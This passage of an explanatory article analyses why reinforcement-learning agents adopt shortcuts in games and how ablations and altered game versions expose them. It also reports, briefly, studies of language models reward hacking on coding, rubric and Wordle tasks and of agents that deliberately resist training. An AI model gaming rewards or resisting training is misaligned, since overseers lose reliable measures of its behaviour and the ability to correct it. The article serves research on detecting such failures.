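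*“Superstition” in the Network* by Bontrager, Khalifa and colleagues (2019) is an early study of such problems. They used A2C, a standard algorithm at the time, to train five agents on each of four games designed so that the most obvious rewards lead away from the best strategy. The researchers already noted that newer methods might solve these games, but the study is still useful because it describes how the agents' behaviour changed during training.

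In the game Invest, the agent can give some of its points to a banker and get more back later. One banker turns 3 points into 5 after 30 time steps, another turns 7 into 15 after 60, and a third turns 5 into 10 after 90. Early in training, the agents moved at random, bumped into all three bankers and scored fairly well by accident. They then learned that touching a banker lowers the score and stopped investing, first with the slowest banker and last with the quickest, so their scores fell. Later they rediscovered the quickest banker, but after investing they would run to a far corner of the map and wait there for the payout. The walk took about as long as the delay, and the agents apparently learned to associate the reward with touching the corner. They ended with an average of 69.6 points, while the best of six planning programs, which could simulate the game in advance, averaged 190.

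In Flower, another of the games, seeds worth nothing grow into flowers worth up to ten points. The agent's score rose as it learned where the seeds were, then dropped as it came to collect them too quickly for any to grow. The pushes in the corridor could not have this effect, because a small enough step along the exact gradient never lowers the average reward. The Flower agent must have been working from a poor estimate of the consequences. Bontrager and colleagues suggest that it learned the value of collecting while it was still slow and did not account for how its own speed changed that value.

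A third game, DeceptiCoins, comes closest to a choice between a shortcut and a longer route. The agent can take a nearby coin, which traps it on a poor path, or walk further to a path with more coins. The agents found the better path on the smallest level and usually on the middle one, but on the largest they took the nearby coin. Unlike the corridor jumper, they scored below the maximum, so anyone who knew the maximum could have spotted the problem from the score alone.

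### When every level is the same

Training on identical levels favors a shortcut because the agent never encounters a level where the shortcut fails. Suppose some corridors have a ceiling too low for jumping, and the agent can't tell which ones before it acts. Jumping then earns 0.95 times the share of corridors with a high ceiling, while fighting still earns 0.90. Fighting is better if more than one corridor in nineteen has a low ceiling.

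Varying the levels has much less effect on the first push. With a low ceiling in one corridor out of ten, jumping earns 0.855 on average, but at the start of training the push toward jumping is still about 15 times the push toward striking. So the mix of levels determines which option is best in the long run, but which one the agent learns first depends on what it does while still acting randomly. An agent that can see the ceiling could also learn to fight under low ceilings and keep jumping everywhere else.

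If nothing in a game varies, an agent may be able to ignore the screen and follow an open-loop policy, which is a fixed sequence of actions. Atari games are deterministic by default, so the same actions from the same start always have the same result. *Go-Explore* (2019) used this property deliberately. In its first phase, the program searched the adventure game Montezuma's Revenge for promising places and stored the sequence of actions that led to each one, without training a neural network. It got through the first level in 57 of 100 runs. Small random disturbances would have made these sequences fail, so a second phase trained a policy that could cope with them. When Bontrager and colleagues designed a game about eating mints, they scattered the mints at random because they expected an agent to memorise a perfect path through a fixed layout.

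### When the steps along the way earn reward

Designers often reward intermediate steps to signal progress to an agent, as SMAC does by rewarding damage. In the corridor, they might give a small reward for closing in on an enemy. This would make the fighting sequence easier to find, but it would also let an agent collect points by stepping back and forth without striking, unless something stopped it.

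*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) analyses how small such a reward can be and still ruin the result. Its example has three states. The agent spends most of its time in a common state that earns 0, and at each step its attempt to leave succeeds with only a small probability ε. Leaving takes it to an intermediate state that earns −1. From there it can stay or move on to the goal, which earns a large reward M and sends it back to the common state. The best policy always moves on and earns an average of ε(M − 1)/(1 + 2ε) per step, whereas an agent that stays in the intermediate state earns −1 per step, the worst possible result.

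Now suppose the designer mistakenly rewards the intermediate state with M/20 instead of −1. Take M = 100 and ε = 0.01. An agent that keeps moving collects about 1.03 points of the mistaken reward per step, and one that stays collects 5. Training on the mistaken reward therefore favours staying, even though moving earns about 0.97 points of true reward per step and staying loses 1. Marklund and colleagues prove that this happens for any fixed degree of confusion between a state's own reward and its value as a route to later reward, provided M is large enough and ε small enough.

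They identify two conditions that make an environment vulnerable. The agent can't return often to the states with high reward, and it can easily stay in, or return to, a state that matters only as a step towards them. Their theorem covers only the three-state example, and they leave a general version to future work. But they point to similar behaviour in two Atari games from a 2018 experiment, in which Borja Ibarz and colleagues trained agents on rewards learned from human feedback.

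In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent has to use a ladder on its way to a key. The learned reward gave credit for reaching the top rung, so the agent stayed there indefinitely. It could collect that credit repeatedly, whereas completing the level would have ended the game. In Private Eye, the agent moved left and right below a window where a suspect was hiding and collected learned reward without catching him. Sometimes it jumped towards the suspect and missed. Marklund and colleagues think the learned reward may also have given credit for almost catching him, which they regard as a separate fault.

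People can introduce this confusion without meaning to. Someone comparing two short clips of play will tend to prefer the one that ends in a promising position. If the algorithm assumes the person judged only what happened in the clip, it will assign reward to the position itself.

### Five stages for removing a behaviour

Further training may also fail to remove a shortcut once the agent has learned it. In 2026, Brown, Kirch and colleagues described five stages by which reinforcement learning removes an unwanted behaviour, and argued that the behaviour can survive if any stage fails. They studied agents that deliberately resist training, but stress that ordinary flaws in the training setup can have the same effect.

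| Stage | What has to happen | In the corridor |
|---|---|---|
| Opportunity | Training includes situations that bring out the behaviour | It does, at every enemy |
| Execution failure | The agent sometimes does something else | Often at first, rarely later |
| Reward change | Doing something else earns more reward | It earns less |
| Policy update | The algorithm turns the difference into a change of policy | It strengthens the jump |
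| Generalisation | The change carries over to other situations | The jumping habit may spread |

The corridor's shortcut survives the reward stage. Brown and colleagues summarise this stage as the covariance between the reward and the agent's tendency towards the unwanted behaviour. For a single option, this covariance is exactly p(r − r̄), the push we calculated earlier. The jump's covariance is positive as long as the agent still sometimes does something else, so this stage reinforces the behaviour it should remove. The boat in CoastRunners circled its lagoon for the same reason.

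Other cases fail at other stages. The CoinRun agent's shortcut never failed during training, because the coin never moved. In Invest, the better strategy earned more, but the payout came so late that the algorithm had trouble connecting it to the investment, which is a failure at the update stage. A rare success may also have little effect at this stage, because some algorithms limit how much a single batch of experience can change the policy. An agent that learns not to jump under low ceilings may still jump everywhere else, which is a failure of generalisation.

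The account organises possible causes, and Brown and colleagues developed it from experiments in which language models debated each other. Nobody seems to have tested it on game shortcuts, but it does suggest different repairs for different failures. For example, more varied levels would help the CoinRun agent but not the boat, because the boat's problem is its reward.

### Does more exploration help?

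If an agent settles on a shortcut because it rarely tries anything else, making it explore more may help, and there is some support for this. One common technique is an entropy bonus, an extra reward for keeping the policy random. With the bonus, training ends with each option's probability proportional to e raised to r/τ, where r is the option's expected reward and τ is the weight of the bonus. With τ = 0.1, the corridor agent would jump about 62% of the time and fight about 38%. It would still fight this often because fighting is nearly as good as jumping. If fights succeeded only half the time, the agent would choose them about 1% of the time.

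*SAGE* (2025) reports a practical case outside games, in which researchers trained a language model to rewrite search queries. The search engine was already good, so the model could earn a high reward by copying the original query, and it stopped looking for better versions. The researchers penalised exact copies to force it to explore, and report that further experiments supported the change. But because the penalty targeted this specific shortcut, we can infer little from the result about whether exploring more widely would have been enough.

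Exploration also finds shortcuts. In 51 of the 57 Go-Explore runs that got through the first level of Montezuma's Revenge, the highest-scoring sequence used a little-known bug. Certain actions let the player stay indefinitely in the treasure room at the end of the level, where gems worth 1,000 points keep appearing. Because the researchers had recognised the bug, they were able to remove these sequences before training a policy. In *First return, then explore* (2020), a later version of the program learned to sacrifice lives to get past hazards, since losing a life carried no penalty. Stronger exploration may also explain why the NetHack agent found the hallucination trick that earlier algorithms had missed.

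Some exploration methods also favour the score directly. *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* (Mhammedi and Cohan, 2026) describes a search that runs many copies of a game at once and regularly restarts the failed ones from the position with the highest score so far, using unfamiliarity only to break ties. This is efficient when rewards are rare, but if a loop of actions kept adding points, the search would always choose positions from that loop.

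Evidence from language models supports this. *SimHack* (2026), which draws on 325 training runs on coding tasks, finds that reward hacking begins sooner when the model makes more attempts at each problem. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), hacking began between step 68 and step 478, depending on which scoring bias the model could exploit. The researchers suggest that a model soon discovers a bias that tends to accompany real success, but needs more exploration to discover others. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) found a similar pattern without further training. Language-model agents playing Wordle often needed several games to find a hidden solution, but once they had used it, they almost always used it again.

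These results are compatible because some shortcuts earn less than the intended behaviour and others earn more. The nearby coin in DeceptiCoins earns less than the longer path, so an agent that explores further has a reason to abandon it. Further exploration has the opposite effect with the treasure-room bug, which earns more than finishing the level. The shortcut also earns more in the corridor, where an agent that tried jumping and fighting a million times each would know their success rates almost exactly and would still jump.

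## What does taking an action away from the agent show?

An agent that jumps past ten enemies gets the same score whether or not it can fight. A tester can test whether it can fight by forbidding the jump and watching what the agent does instead. This is an ablation, the removal of one component to measure how much performance depends on it. A single ablation is easy to misread, so it helps to also forbid other actions for comparison, train new agents that never had the suspect action, and penalize the action or make it unreliable instead of removing it.

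### Masking the jump

Masking forbids an action by setting its probability to zero and rescaling the others so that they sum to one. Write π(a | s) for the probability that the policy picks action a in situation s, and let m(a) be 0 for a forbidden action and 1 for any other. The masked policy is

π′(a | s) = m(a) π(a | s) / Σ m(b) π(b | s)

where the sum runs over all actions b. In a softmax policy, programmers usually get the same result by replacing the forbidden action's number with a huge negative one. Huang and Ontañón (2020), in *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms*, give a simple example. Four equally likely actions have a probability of 0.25 each, and masking one leaves three at 0.33.

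Researchers mostly use masks to rule out invalid moves, such as buying an item without enough gold. In an ablation, the tester masks the jump, a valid move, to see how the agent plays without it. The agent gets no further training, so it has to rely on what it has already learned.

Suppose the jumper in the corridor jumps 97% of the time and picks each of the other three actions 1% of the time. Masking the jump raises the probability of each of those three to 1/3. The agent then moves left, moves right and strikes in that order with probability 1/27. The fight succeeds nine times out of ten after that sequence, so the agent's chance of getting past an enemy is 1/30, and its expected score falls from 7.62 to about 0.03. The fighter never jumps, so its score stays at 5.86, which puts it 5.83 points ahead of the jumper instead of 1.76 behind.

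The mask magnifies behaviour that hardly mattered before. The three remaining actions made up 3% of the jumper's choices and now make up all of them, and the split among them may be an accident of training. An agent that chooses with the same probabilities at every step is most likely to complete the fighting sequence when the split is equal. If it moved left 80% of the time and divided the rest evenly, it would complete the sequence less than 1% of the time. An agent that always takes its highest-rated action would switch to its second choice, and it would score nothing if that were moving left.

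The tester also has to mask every action that includes the forbidden move. For example, the full Atari set has 18 actions because it combines nine joystick positions with a fire button that is either up or down. Taking fire away means masking the nine actions that press the button.

### Masking the other actions

The jumper's collapse could mean that it depends on jumping, or that any interference ruins it. Masking the other actions one at a time helps show which is true.

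| Action masked | Jumper's score | Fighter's score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.62 | 5.86 |
| Jump | 0.03 | 5.86 |
| Left, right or strike | 7.62 | 0.46 |

The fighter's 0.46 depends on the assumptions that it picks evenly among the other three actions when the mask blocks its next move, and that a jump works from any distance. Under these assumptions, it jumps one time in three when blocked, which gets it past an enemy about 32% of the time.

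The jumper's 7.62 without the strike may be the most informative number in the table. An agent that was fighting would need the strike, so the jumper can't be fighting. This result is also easier to trust than the collapse, because the jumper behaves exactly as it did before and we don't have to wonder how it copes with a strange situation. However, the result only shows that the jumper doesn't fight. It could still have learned how to fight but prefer to jump.

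To check whether an agent is generally fragile, the tester needs to mask an action the agent often uses but could do without. Masking an action it never picks changes nothing, even if the policy is very fragile. The jumper has no suitable action in the corridor, so the tester would have to look for one elsewhere in the game.

### Training again without the jump

The tester can find out whether the corridor is playable without jumping by training agents from scratch with the jump masked throughout. Masking the jump only after training can't show this, because the agent had no need to learn another way through.

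In the corridor, an agent trained without the jump action should learn to fight. An agent that picks at random among the three remaining actions has its first successful fight after about 30 enemies, compared with 71 when it could also jump. The first push towards fighting is about three times as strong, 0.032 instead of 0.010. Because nothing else earns a reward, fighting always earns more than the average, and training keeps strengthening it. The new agent can therefore reach the fighter's 5.86. The designers' oversight gave the jumper its opportunity, but the game allows fighting and the training method can find the skill, so the deficiency is in the policy that the jumper learned.

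*Obstacle Tower Without Human Demonstrations* (Pleines, Jitsev and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent trained with a reduced set of actions in Obstacle Tower, a 3D game about climbing a tower of randomly generated floors. The agent could move forward, turn and jump, but not step backward or sideways. It reached about the sixth floor on average in new towers with familiar scenery, so those floors evidently don't require the missing moves. But the researchers didn't train an agent with the full set, so we can't tell how much those moves would have helped.

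Kanervisto, Scheller and Hautamäki (2020), in *Action Space Shaping in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, compared different sets of actions to make games easier to learn, not to find shortcuts. Their results show how removing an action can change a score for reasons unrelated to shortcuts. In Obstacle Tower, agents that could move backward learned more slowly, probably because an agent acting at random keeps undoing its own forward steps. In two StarCraft II tasks, collecting resources and building soldiers, removing unnecessary actions improved scores even before the agents had learned anything.

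Removing actions had the opposite effect in Doom. The experiments started with moving forward, turning left and, for the fighting task, attacking, then added turning right, moving backward and stepping sideways. Agents with more actions did better in the harder tasks, which were fighting enemies and surviving in a maze by collecting medical kits. Across six Atari games, the number of actions made no clear difference on average. But in the racing game Enduro, agents with all 18 actions outperformed agents with only the nine that the game uses, even though the extra actions let them do nothing new.

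A higher score after retraining is weak evidence that the missing action was a shortcut, because the game may simply have become easier to learn. The tester should train several agents with all actions, several without the suspect action and several without some other action. If the agents without the suspect action fail, the game may require it or the training may be too weak. For example, Kanervisto and colleagues found that masking actions while they were unavailable was crucial for learning the soldier-building task at all.

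The mask should stay on when the tester measures the new agents' scores. Huang and Ontañón trained agents to harvest resources in a small strategy game, with a mask that kept them from selecting the wrong units. These agents scored 40 on maps of every size, but when the researchers removed the mask after training, the average score fell to 33.5 on the smallest map and about 17 on the two largest. During training, a mask blocks updates to the number the agent assigns to a forbidden action, so the agent doesn't learn to avoid that action. An agent trained without the jump might likewise jump at bad moments once the mask is removed.

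### Making the jump costly or unreliable

A gentler test is to penalize the agent for each jump and continue its training. The right penalty depends on how much the jump is worth. Getting past an enemy earns a point and the chance to score on the remaining enemies, so the jump's advantage of five percentage points is worth most at the start of the corridor. It is worth about 0.33 points at the first enemy, if the agent would fight all the others, and 0.05 at the last. The best policy is still to jump every time if the penalty is below 0.05, to jump past the early enemies and fight the later ones if it is between 0.05 and 0.33, and to fight every time if it is above 0.33.

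If the jumper starts fighting well after a few runs, it probably already had the skill, but if it takes as long as an untrained agent, it probably didn't. Shah and colleagues use a similar standard when they ask whether an agent could learn the intended task much faster than from scratch. The agent has to keep training during the test, because penalizing an agent that has stopped learning lowers its score without changing what it does.

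The penalty can also be too high. Huang and Ontañón tested penalising invalid moves as an alternative to masking them. On the smallest map, agents that lost 0.01 points per invalid move learned to score 40. Agents that lost 1 point per invalid move stopped making them but also harvested nothing. Most of the moves in that game were invalid, so penalising a single action should do less harm, but trying several amounts would still be sensible.

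Making the jump unreliable is a way to test an agent that has stopped learning. If one jump in ten fails at random, the jumper's expected score drops to 4.67, below the fighter's 5.86. If half the jumps fail, it drops to about 0.90. The agent still meets each enemy and jumps as usual, so its surroundings are familiar until a jump fails.

Taking the jump away shows how heavily the agent depends on it, but not whether the agent has an alternative. In the corridor, a failed attempt ends the run. A game that allowed a second attempt would be more useful, because the tester could see whether the agent then tried to fight or to jump again.

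### Reading the results together

The first three tests can give several combinations of results.

| Jump masked | Strike masked | New agents without the jump | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score collapses | Score holds | Learn to fight | The agent relies on the jump and doesn't fight, although fighting can be learned |
| Score collapses | Score holds | Fail | The game may require the jump, or the training may be too weak |
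| Score collapses | Score collapses | Learn to fight | The agent uses both actions, or any change upsets it |
| Score holds | Score collapses | Learn to fight | The agent fights |
| Score holds | Score holds | Learn to fight | The agent can switch between methods, or it has another way past |

The jumper produces the first row, but that pattern alone doesn't identify a shortcut. If we treat the strike as the suspect action instead, fighting looks like the shortcut. The fighter's performance collapses without the strike but is unaffected by losing the jump. New agents trained without the strike learn to jump and score 7.62, so agents appear to do better without fighting.

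Taking away a key action makes a legitimate skill fail, just as it does a shortcut. The two differ only in whether the designers intended them, so the tester should state before testing which skill the game is meant to require and which actions that skill needs. Otherwise, the tester could easily label whichever action mattered most as the shortcut.

Masking an action also reveals little about cue shortcuts. An agent playing Pong has to move its paddle up and down whether it follows the ball or the opponent's paddle, so it fails without those actions.

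### Restricting fire in River Raid

In the Atari game River Raid, the player flies a jet along a river, scores points by shooting targets and loses a jet after hitting an enemy or the riverbank. Blüml and colleagues tested agents that had learned only on the original game. In the test version, which comes from a suite of modified Atari games called HackAtari, the player can fire only when facing a bridge or in a narrow passage. The researchers made this change in the game's memory and did not rescale the agents' action probabilities, so an agent that tries to fire at other times presumably gets no shot.

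Three of the five training methods, DQN, M-DQN and i-DQN, estimate how much reward each action will bring. The other two, PPO and IMPALA, adjust the policy directly. The last column below, calculated from the paper's scores, gives the share of each agent's lead over random play that remained in the new version. Random play scored 1,534 in the original version and 520 in the new one.

| Agent | Original game | Fire restricted | Lead over random play kept |
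|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 14,030 | 757 | 2% |
| PPO | 16,186 | 933 | 3% |
| M-DQN | 15,340 | 1,155 | 5% |
| IMPALA | 17,421 | 1,656 | 7% |
| i-DQN | 11,251 | 1,573 | 11% |

People's average score rose from 2,407 to 13,223. As in the corridor, the ranking of people and agents reversed. The agents had all beaten the human average by a wide margin in the original game, but they scored far below it when they could rarely fire.

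The human scores provide some of the evidence that retraining the agent would, because they show that a player can do well with little shooting. However, the participants always played the original game first, for at least 25 minutes, so they had more practice when they reached the new version. The scoring also seems to have changed. According to Blüml and colleagues, players of the new version can earn points by dodging enemies, whereas the original game gives points for destroying them. This could explain part of the fivefold rise, and it makes scores from the two versions hard to compare directly.

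In River Raid, players are also meant to shoot, so it would be odd to call shooting a shortcut. The narrower conclusion is that the agents didn't manage by steering alone when they couldn't shoot obstacles out of the way. Finding out whether they could have learned to do so would require training agents in the restricted version, which Blüml and colleagues did not do.

### A missing skill or an unfamiliar situation?

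When an agent can't fire, the enemies it would have shot stay on the screen. It soon faces a more crowded river than it usually met in training, and it may fail because the scene is new. In the same study, when the researchers changed River Raid's colours without restricting fire, all five agents scored between 234 and 721, which is worse than random play. If new colours alone can make these agents fail, their collapse with restricted fire is weak evidence about their skill at steering.

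Two other agents provide a better test. They received masked images that mark out the game's objects, instead of the ordinary picture. One scored 7,948 in the original game, 7,638 with the new colours, and 523 with fire restricted, which is about the same as random play. The other scored 7,958 in the original game, 7,850 with the new colours, and 1,677 with fire restricted. Sensitivity to colour therefore can't explain why both scored so much lower with fire restricted. The extra enemies may still have disrupted their play, which a change of colour doesn't test.

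In the corridor, the tester can look at the agent's first choice after masking the jump. The jumper has often stood in front of an enemy, so the view is familiar, and if it knew how to fight, it should at least start correctly by moving left. Later choices are harder to judge because a jumper that has moved away from an enemy may never have seen it from that distance. The tester could also start the agent from positions recorded during the fighter's runs, or let it practise briefly without the jump. A little practice should restore the agent's score if the only problem is an unfamiliar view, but an agent that lacks the skill should learn about as slowly as a new one.

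Even the jumper's leftover preferences may mislead the tester. *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2026) argues that when training discourages an action where it is invalid, the effect can spread through the network's shared parameters and suppress the action where it would be valid, including in situations the agent has never visited. If the jumper learned in an empty part of the level that striking achieves nothing, it might also rarely strike in front of an enemy. The tester could then wrongly conclude that it had tried fighting and failed. Brief practice should help here too, provided the agent still strikes often enough to discover that striking works.

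### Sliding along walls

Some shortcuts use an action that the agent also needs for the intended task. The boat in CoastRunners has to turn to race, so masking its turns would stop both the circling and the racing. In these cases the tester can keep the action available and remove the effect that makes the shortcut possible.

Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019), in *Sim2Real Predictivity*, took an action away from simulated robots that learn to navigate to a given point indoors. The robots can move forward 25 centimetres, turn left or right by 30 degrees, or stop. When a simulated robot hits a wall at an angle, it slides along the wall, as characters do in many video games, whereas a real robot stops. The simulator measured each step as the straight line from start to finish, even if that line cut through a wall. Agents learned to exploit this and seemed to find paths shorter than the shortest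 possible route.

The researchers built three arrangements of cardboard obstacles in a room, scanned them into the simulator and ran the same trips in both places. Nine trained agents made 810 runs in total. The researchers then calculated the correlation, across the nine agents, between scores in the simulator and scores on a real robot. A correlation of 1 means that the simulated scores predict the real ones perfectly, and 0 means that the two have no linear relation.

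| Measure | Correlation with sliding | Correlation without sliding |
|---|---|---|
| Share of trips completed | 0.18 | 0.844 |
| Completed trips, with less credit for longer paths | 0.603 | 0.875 |

With sliding on, the second measure ranked nine of the 36 pairs of agents differently in the simulator than in reality. With sliding off, that fell to five. The agents were the same in both cases, so the improvement came entirely from the test. The real robot also provides an independent check, which most game ablations lack, on whether the score without the shortcut is more meaningful.

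Blocking an exploit may not explain all of the improvement. With sliding on, nearly every agent completed almost all its trips in the simulator, so there was little difference between agents to compare with the real results. Any change that made the simulated test harder might have raised the correlation. The second measure, which leaves more room for differences between agents, also improved, but by less. Nine agents is also a small sample for estimating a correlation.

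The study's other results help to separate learned cheating from ordinary dependence on sliding. Three of the agents had trained with sliding on and six with it off. In a larger set of simulated homes, turning sliding off reduced the first group's average path score from 0.61 to 0.34 and the second group's from 0.63 to 0.46. The second group can't have learned to exploit sliding in training, so part of the drop must occur because sliding helps any agent that bumps into things. The first group's larger drop is what we would expect if it had also learned to cheat, but the groups also differed in that only the second had practised with random errors in its movements.

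On the real robot, the agents that had trained with sliding averaged 0.61, and those that had trained without it averaged 0.55. This is hard to reconcile with the researchers' statement that policies which exploit sliding fail disastrously in the real world. The room was small and had few obstacles, which may have given the agents little opportunity to take shortcuts. The case for turning sliding off in tests is stronger than the case that training with it produces a worse robot. In a later robot study, *Bi-directional Domain Adaptation for Sim2Real Transfer of Embodied Navigation Agents* (2020), the researchers turned sliding off both to make simulated scores more predictive and to keep agents from cheating.

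## What does changing the game show?

Masking rarely reveals a cue shortcut. To catch one, a tester can change the game instead of the agent's actions. A useful change separates the signal the designers meant the agent to use from another signal that happened to accompany it during training.

### The other paddle in Pong

In Pong, two paddles hit a ball back and forth, and a player scores when the other side misses. The agent has to get its paddle to the ball's height. A simple program makes the opponent's paddle follow the ball, so that paddle is nearly always at about the ball's height, and the agent can line up with it instead of the ball.

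*Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues, 2024) tests agents called SCoBots, whose decisions people can read. The agents start from a list of the objects on the screen and calculate relations between them, such as distances and speeds. A small neural network learns to choose actions from those relations, and the researchers then convert it into a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions. They found that in one position from Pong, the tree's choice of move depended on the vertical distance between the two paddles and very little on the ball.

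To measure how closely the opponent tracks the ball, the researchers let a random agent play for 100,000 frames and recorded the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle every ten frames. The correlation was 0.996. If the ball's height is spread evenly over the 156 pixels that a paddle can cover, predicting it from the opponent's paddle leaves a typical error of about 4 pixels. Paddles are 16 pixels tall, so an agent that aims the centre of its paddle at the predicted height can usually be 8 pixels off and still hit the ball. A random agent misses most shots, so the correlation might be different in longer rallies, but the opponent follows the ball in those too.

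The ball flickers on screen, and Delfosse and colleagues suggest that this made the opponent's paddle a more reliable feature for the agent to learn from than the ball.

They tested the idea with two variations of Pong. In NoEnemy, the opponent is invisible but plays as usual. In LazyEnemy, the opponent is visible but stops moving after returning the ball. Both come from HackAtari, the suite that also includes the River Raid variation. An Atari game stores the positions of its objects as numbers in memory, so a program can hold the opponent's paddle still by repeatedly resetting its vertical position, without changing the rest of the game.

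In the original version of Pong, an agent trained on pixels scored 16.4 and the unguided SCoBots scored 17.2. A score is the player's points minus the opponent's, and for reference in the study, a human scored 14.6 and random play scored −20.7. When Delfosse and colleagues hid the opponent, both kinds of agent dropped to the level of random play. Agents trained with DQN, a different algorithm, failed similarly.

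An agent that used only the ball and its own paddle would have played exactly as before, since both were still on the screen. The drop therefore proves that the agents depended on something else. However, hiding the opponent also removes an object that was in every training frame, and a network might play worse for that reason even if it didn't use the opponent as a guide. LazyEnemy avoids this problem because the opponent's paddle stays on the screen, and any single frame could come from an ordinary game. Blüml and colleagues, including Delfosse, count catching the ball against this easier opponent among the simple tasks that agents fail.

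For the SCoBots, the decision tree also shows directly that the distance between the paddles determined the move. Delfosse and colleagues could not read the pixel agents' policies this way, so the explanation is less certain for those agents, though it fits the results of both tests.

### Why importance maps missed the shortcut

Researchers already had tools for looking inside pixel agents, such as importance maps, which mark the parts of the screen that most affect an agent's choice. Delfosse and colleagues' maps for the Pong agents highlighted the agent's own paddle, the ball and the opponent's paddle. These agents could not return the ball once the opponent disappeared, but their maps looked sensible because a good player might also watch all three objects.

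A constructed example shows how a map can be accurate and still miss the shortcut. Let b be the ball's height and e the height of the opponent's paddle, and suppose that the agent aims its paddle at

w e + (1 − w) b

where w is the weight on the opponent. In ordinary Pong, e and b are almost equal, so the agent aims at nearly the same height whatever w is. Training therefore gives it little reason to prefer one weight to another. When the opponent stops moving, the ball can end up far from the opponent's height, and the agent's aim is then off by w times the distance between them. The table assumes a distance of 2 pixels in the original game and 40 in LazyEnemy.

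| Weight on the opponent's paddle | Aim error, original game | Aim error, LazyEnemy | Result in LazyEnemy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2 pixels | 4 pixels | Returns the ball |
| 0.5 | 1 pixel | 20 pixels | Misses |
| 0.9 | 1.8 pixels | 36 pixels | Misses |

All three agents play equally well in ordinary Pong. For each of them, a map would highlight both paddles and the ball, because moving any of them would change where the agent aims. The opponent's paddle might look brighter for the agent with the largest weight, but it would be hard to know what level of brightness is too high, especially as the ball is much smaller than a paddle.

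Importance maps did help researchers find the pinball trick described earlier, in which an agent nudged the table to roll the ball over a switch. That shortcut drew attention to a part of the table that would matter less in ordinary play. The Pong shortcut depends on how the agent combines objects that a competent player might look at anyway, and a map shows only where the important information is, not how the agent uses it.

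Maps can still help researchers decide what to change. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compared attention patterns with robustness in Breakout, a game about knocking bricks out of a wall with a ball. The researchers recoloured the bricks in one test, and the score display and the wall above the bricks in another. They chose areas of similar size, which is a good precaution because a larger change might do more damage wherever it is. They repeated the tests on ten agents per algorithm after every million training steps, so they could see whether robustness changed as attention did.

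### Amidar and CoinRun

Before HackAtari, researchers had already changed games to test what agents had learned. In *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Witty and colleagues (2018) used Amidar, an Atari game in which the player travels along the lines of a grid while avoiding enemies. They distinguished situations that an agent reaches by following its own policy, situations it could reach by acting differently, and situations that can't arise in the game. Their agents made poor decisions in situations only slightly different from familiar ones, even though the researchers had not searched for changes that would cause mistakes.

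The middle group is especially useful for testing shortcuts. If an agent always takes the same route round the grid, its score measures how well it plays along that route. Starting it elsewhere on the grid leaves the rules, colours and objects unchanged, so a person who could play the game would hardly notice. But if the agent fails there, it might only be because it hasn't practised in that part of the game, and the score can't be used to tell what it was relying on.

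The agent's behaviour in CoinRun is more informative. When Langosco and colleagues moved the coin, the agent still avoided the obstacles and ran to the end of the level. Moving the coin had therefore not disrupted its ability to play, since an agent confused by the unfamiliar picture would probably have run into obstacles or stopped.

CoinRun also shows that varied training levels don't necessarily prevent a shortcut. The game belongs to Procgen, a collection of games that generate new levels automatically. *HackAtari* (2024), which introduced the modified Atari games, uses CoinRun as an example of why varying the scenery and layout may not be enough. The levels differed in many ways, but the coin was always at the end, so the agent could learn to handle every difference without needing to look for the coin.

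Moving the coin doesn't show whether an agent has learned to go to the wall at the end or to keep going right, because it will go past the coin in both cases. To find out, a tester would need another change, such as starting the agent in the middle of a level with the end wall on its left.

### Repeating the last action

Changing the game can also expose an open-loop policy, such as the memorised sequences that Go-Explore found in Montezuma's Revenge. Machado and colleagues (2018) recommended testing for this with sticky actions, where the game sometimes repeats the agent's previous action instead of carrying out the new one. Delfosse and colleagues followed that recommendation, with a 0.25 probability of a repeat at each step.

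A repeat does no harm if the new action is the same as the last one. If the agent wants to change its action, though, the change happens on time with a probability of only 0.75. A memorised sequence with k changes of action therefore runs exactly as planned with probability

0.75ᵏ

This is about 6% for ten changes and 0.3% for twenty. An agent that watches the screen can notice that a move was late and correct for it, while a fixed sequence continues unchanged.

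But a shortcut made of one repeated action will pass this test. In the corridor of ten enemies, suppose one agent has memorised ten jumps and another has memorised left, right and strike for each enemy. Repeating a jump changes nothing, so the first agent keeps its expected score of 7.62. The second agent changes its action three times per enemy. If one late move ruins the fight, its chance of getting past an enemy falls from 0.90 to about 0.38. Its expected score then falls from 5.86 to 0.61, so the test would make the jumping agent look more robust.

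If researchers add sticky actions only after training, a fall in the score may mean the agent had memorised a sequence of moves, but it may also come from moves arriving late in a game that needs quick reactions. If they train the agent with sticky actions, it can't depend on a long sequence running on time, so a good score is some evidence that it responds to the screen.

Delfosse and colleagues' results show why scores from two versions of the Atari software are a poor substitute for a controlled test. Their pixel agent scored 13,297 on Kangaroo in the older version, and a separately trained agent scored 790 in the newer one, which has sticky actions. The newer version also holds each action for five frames instead of four, and only the agents for the older version learned from clipped rewards, which limit how much any one reward can count. Any of these differences could have contributed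 to the gap, so it doesn't show that the first agent had memorised the game.

### Making Atari games easier

A changed game can also be harder than the original, and people may then struggle with it too. Blüml and colleagues argue that most earlier robustness tests had this problem, so they tested agents on simplifications, which are variations no harder for people than the original game.

The corridor shows why this is attractive. If the designers make the enemies too tall to jump over but so weak that a strike always works, an agent that has learned to fight should score 10 instead of 5.86, and the jumper should score nothing. Fighting, the intended skill, is now easier, so we can't blame the jumper's failure on a harder task.

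The first version of HackAtari offered 50 variations on 16 games. In their 2025 study, Blüml and colleagues used variations of 17 games, and give the number of variations as both 30 and 32. They tested the same kinds of agents as in River Raid, again without any practice on the variations. The probability of a repeated action was set to 0.25, so a long memorised sequence is unlikely to explain good scores on the originals.

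People were tested on 15 of the games, and their scores improved on most. IMPALA, one of the pixel-based methods, lost more than half its performance on 10 of the 15. The abstract describes large drops on simplified games as systematic across algorithms and network designs, which suggests that the problem is not specific to one training method. The researchers chose which changes to test, so the results don't show that agents would fail on two thirds of all possible simplifications.

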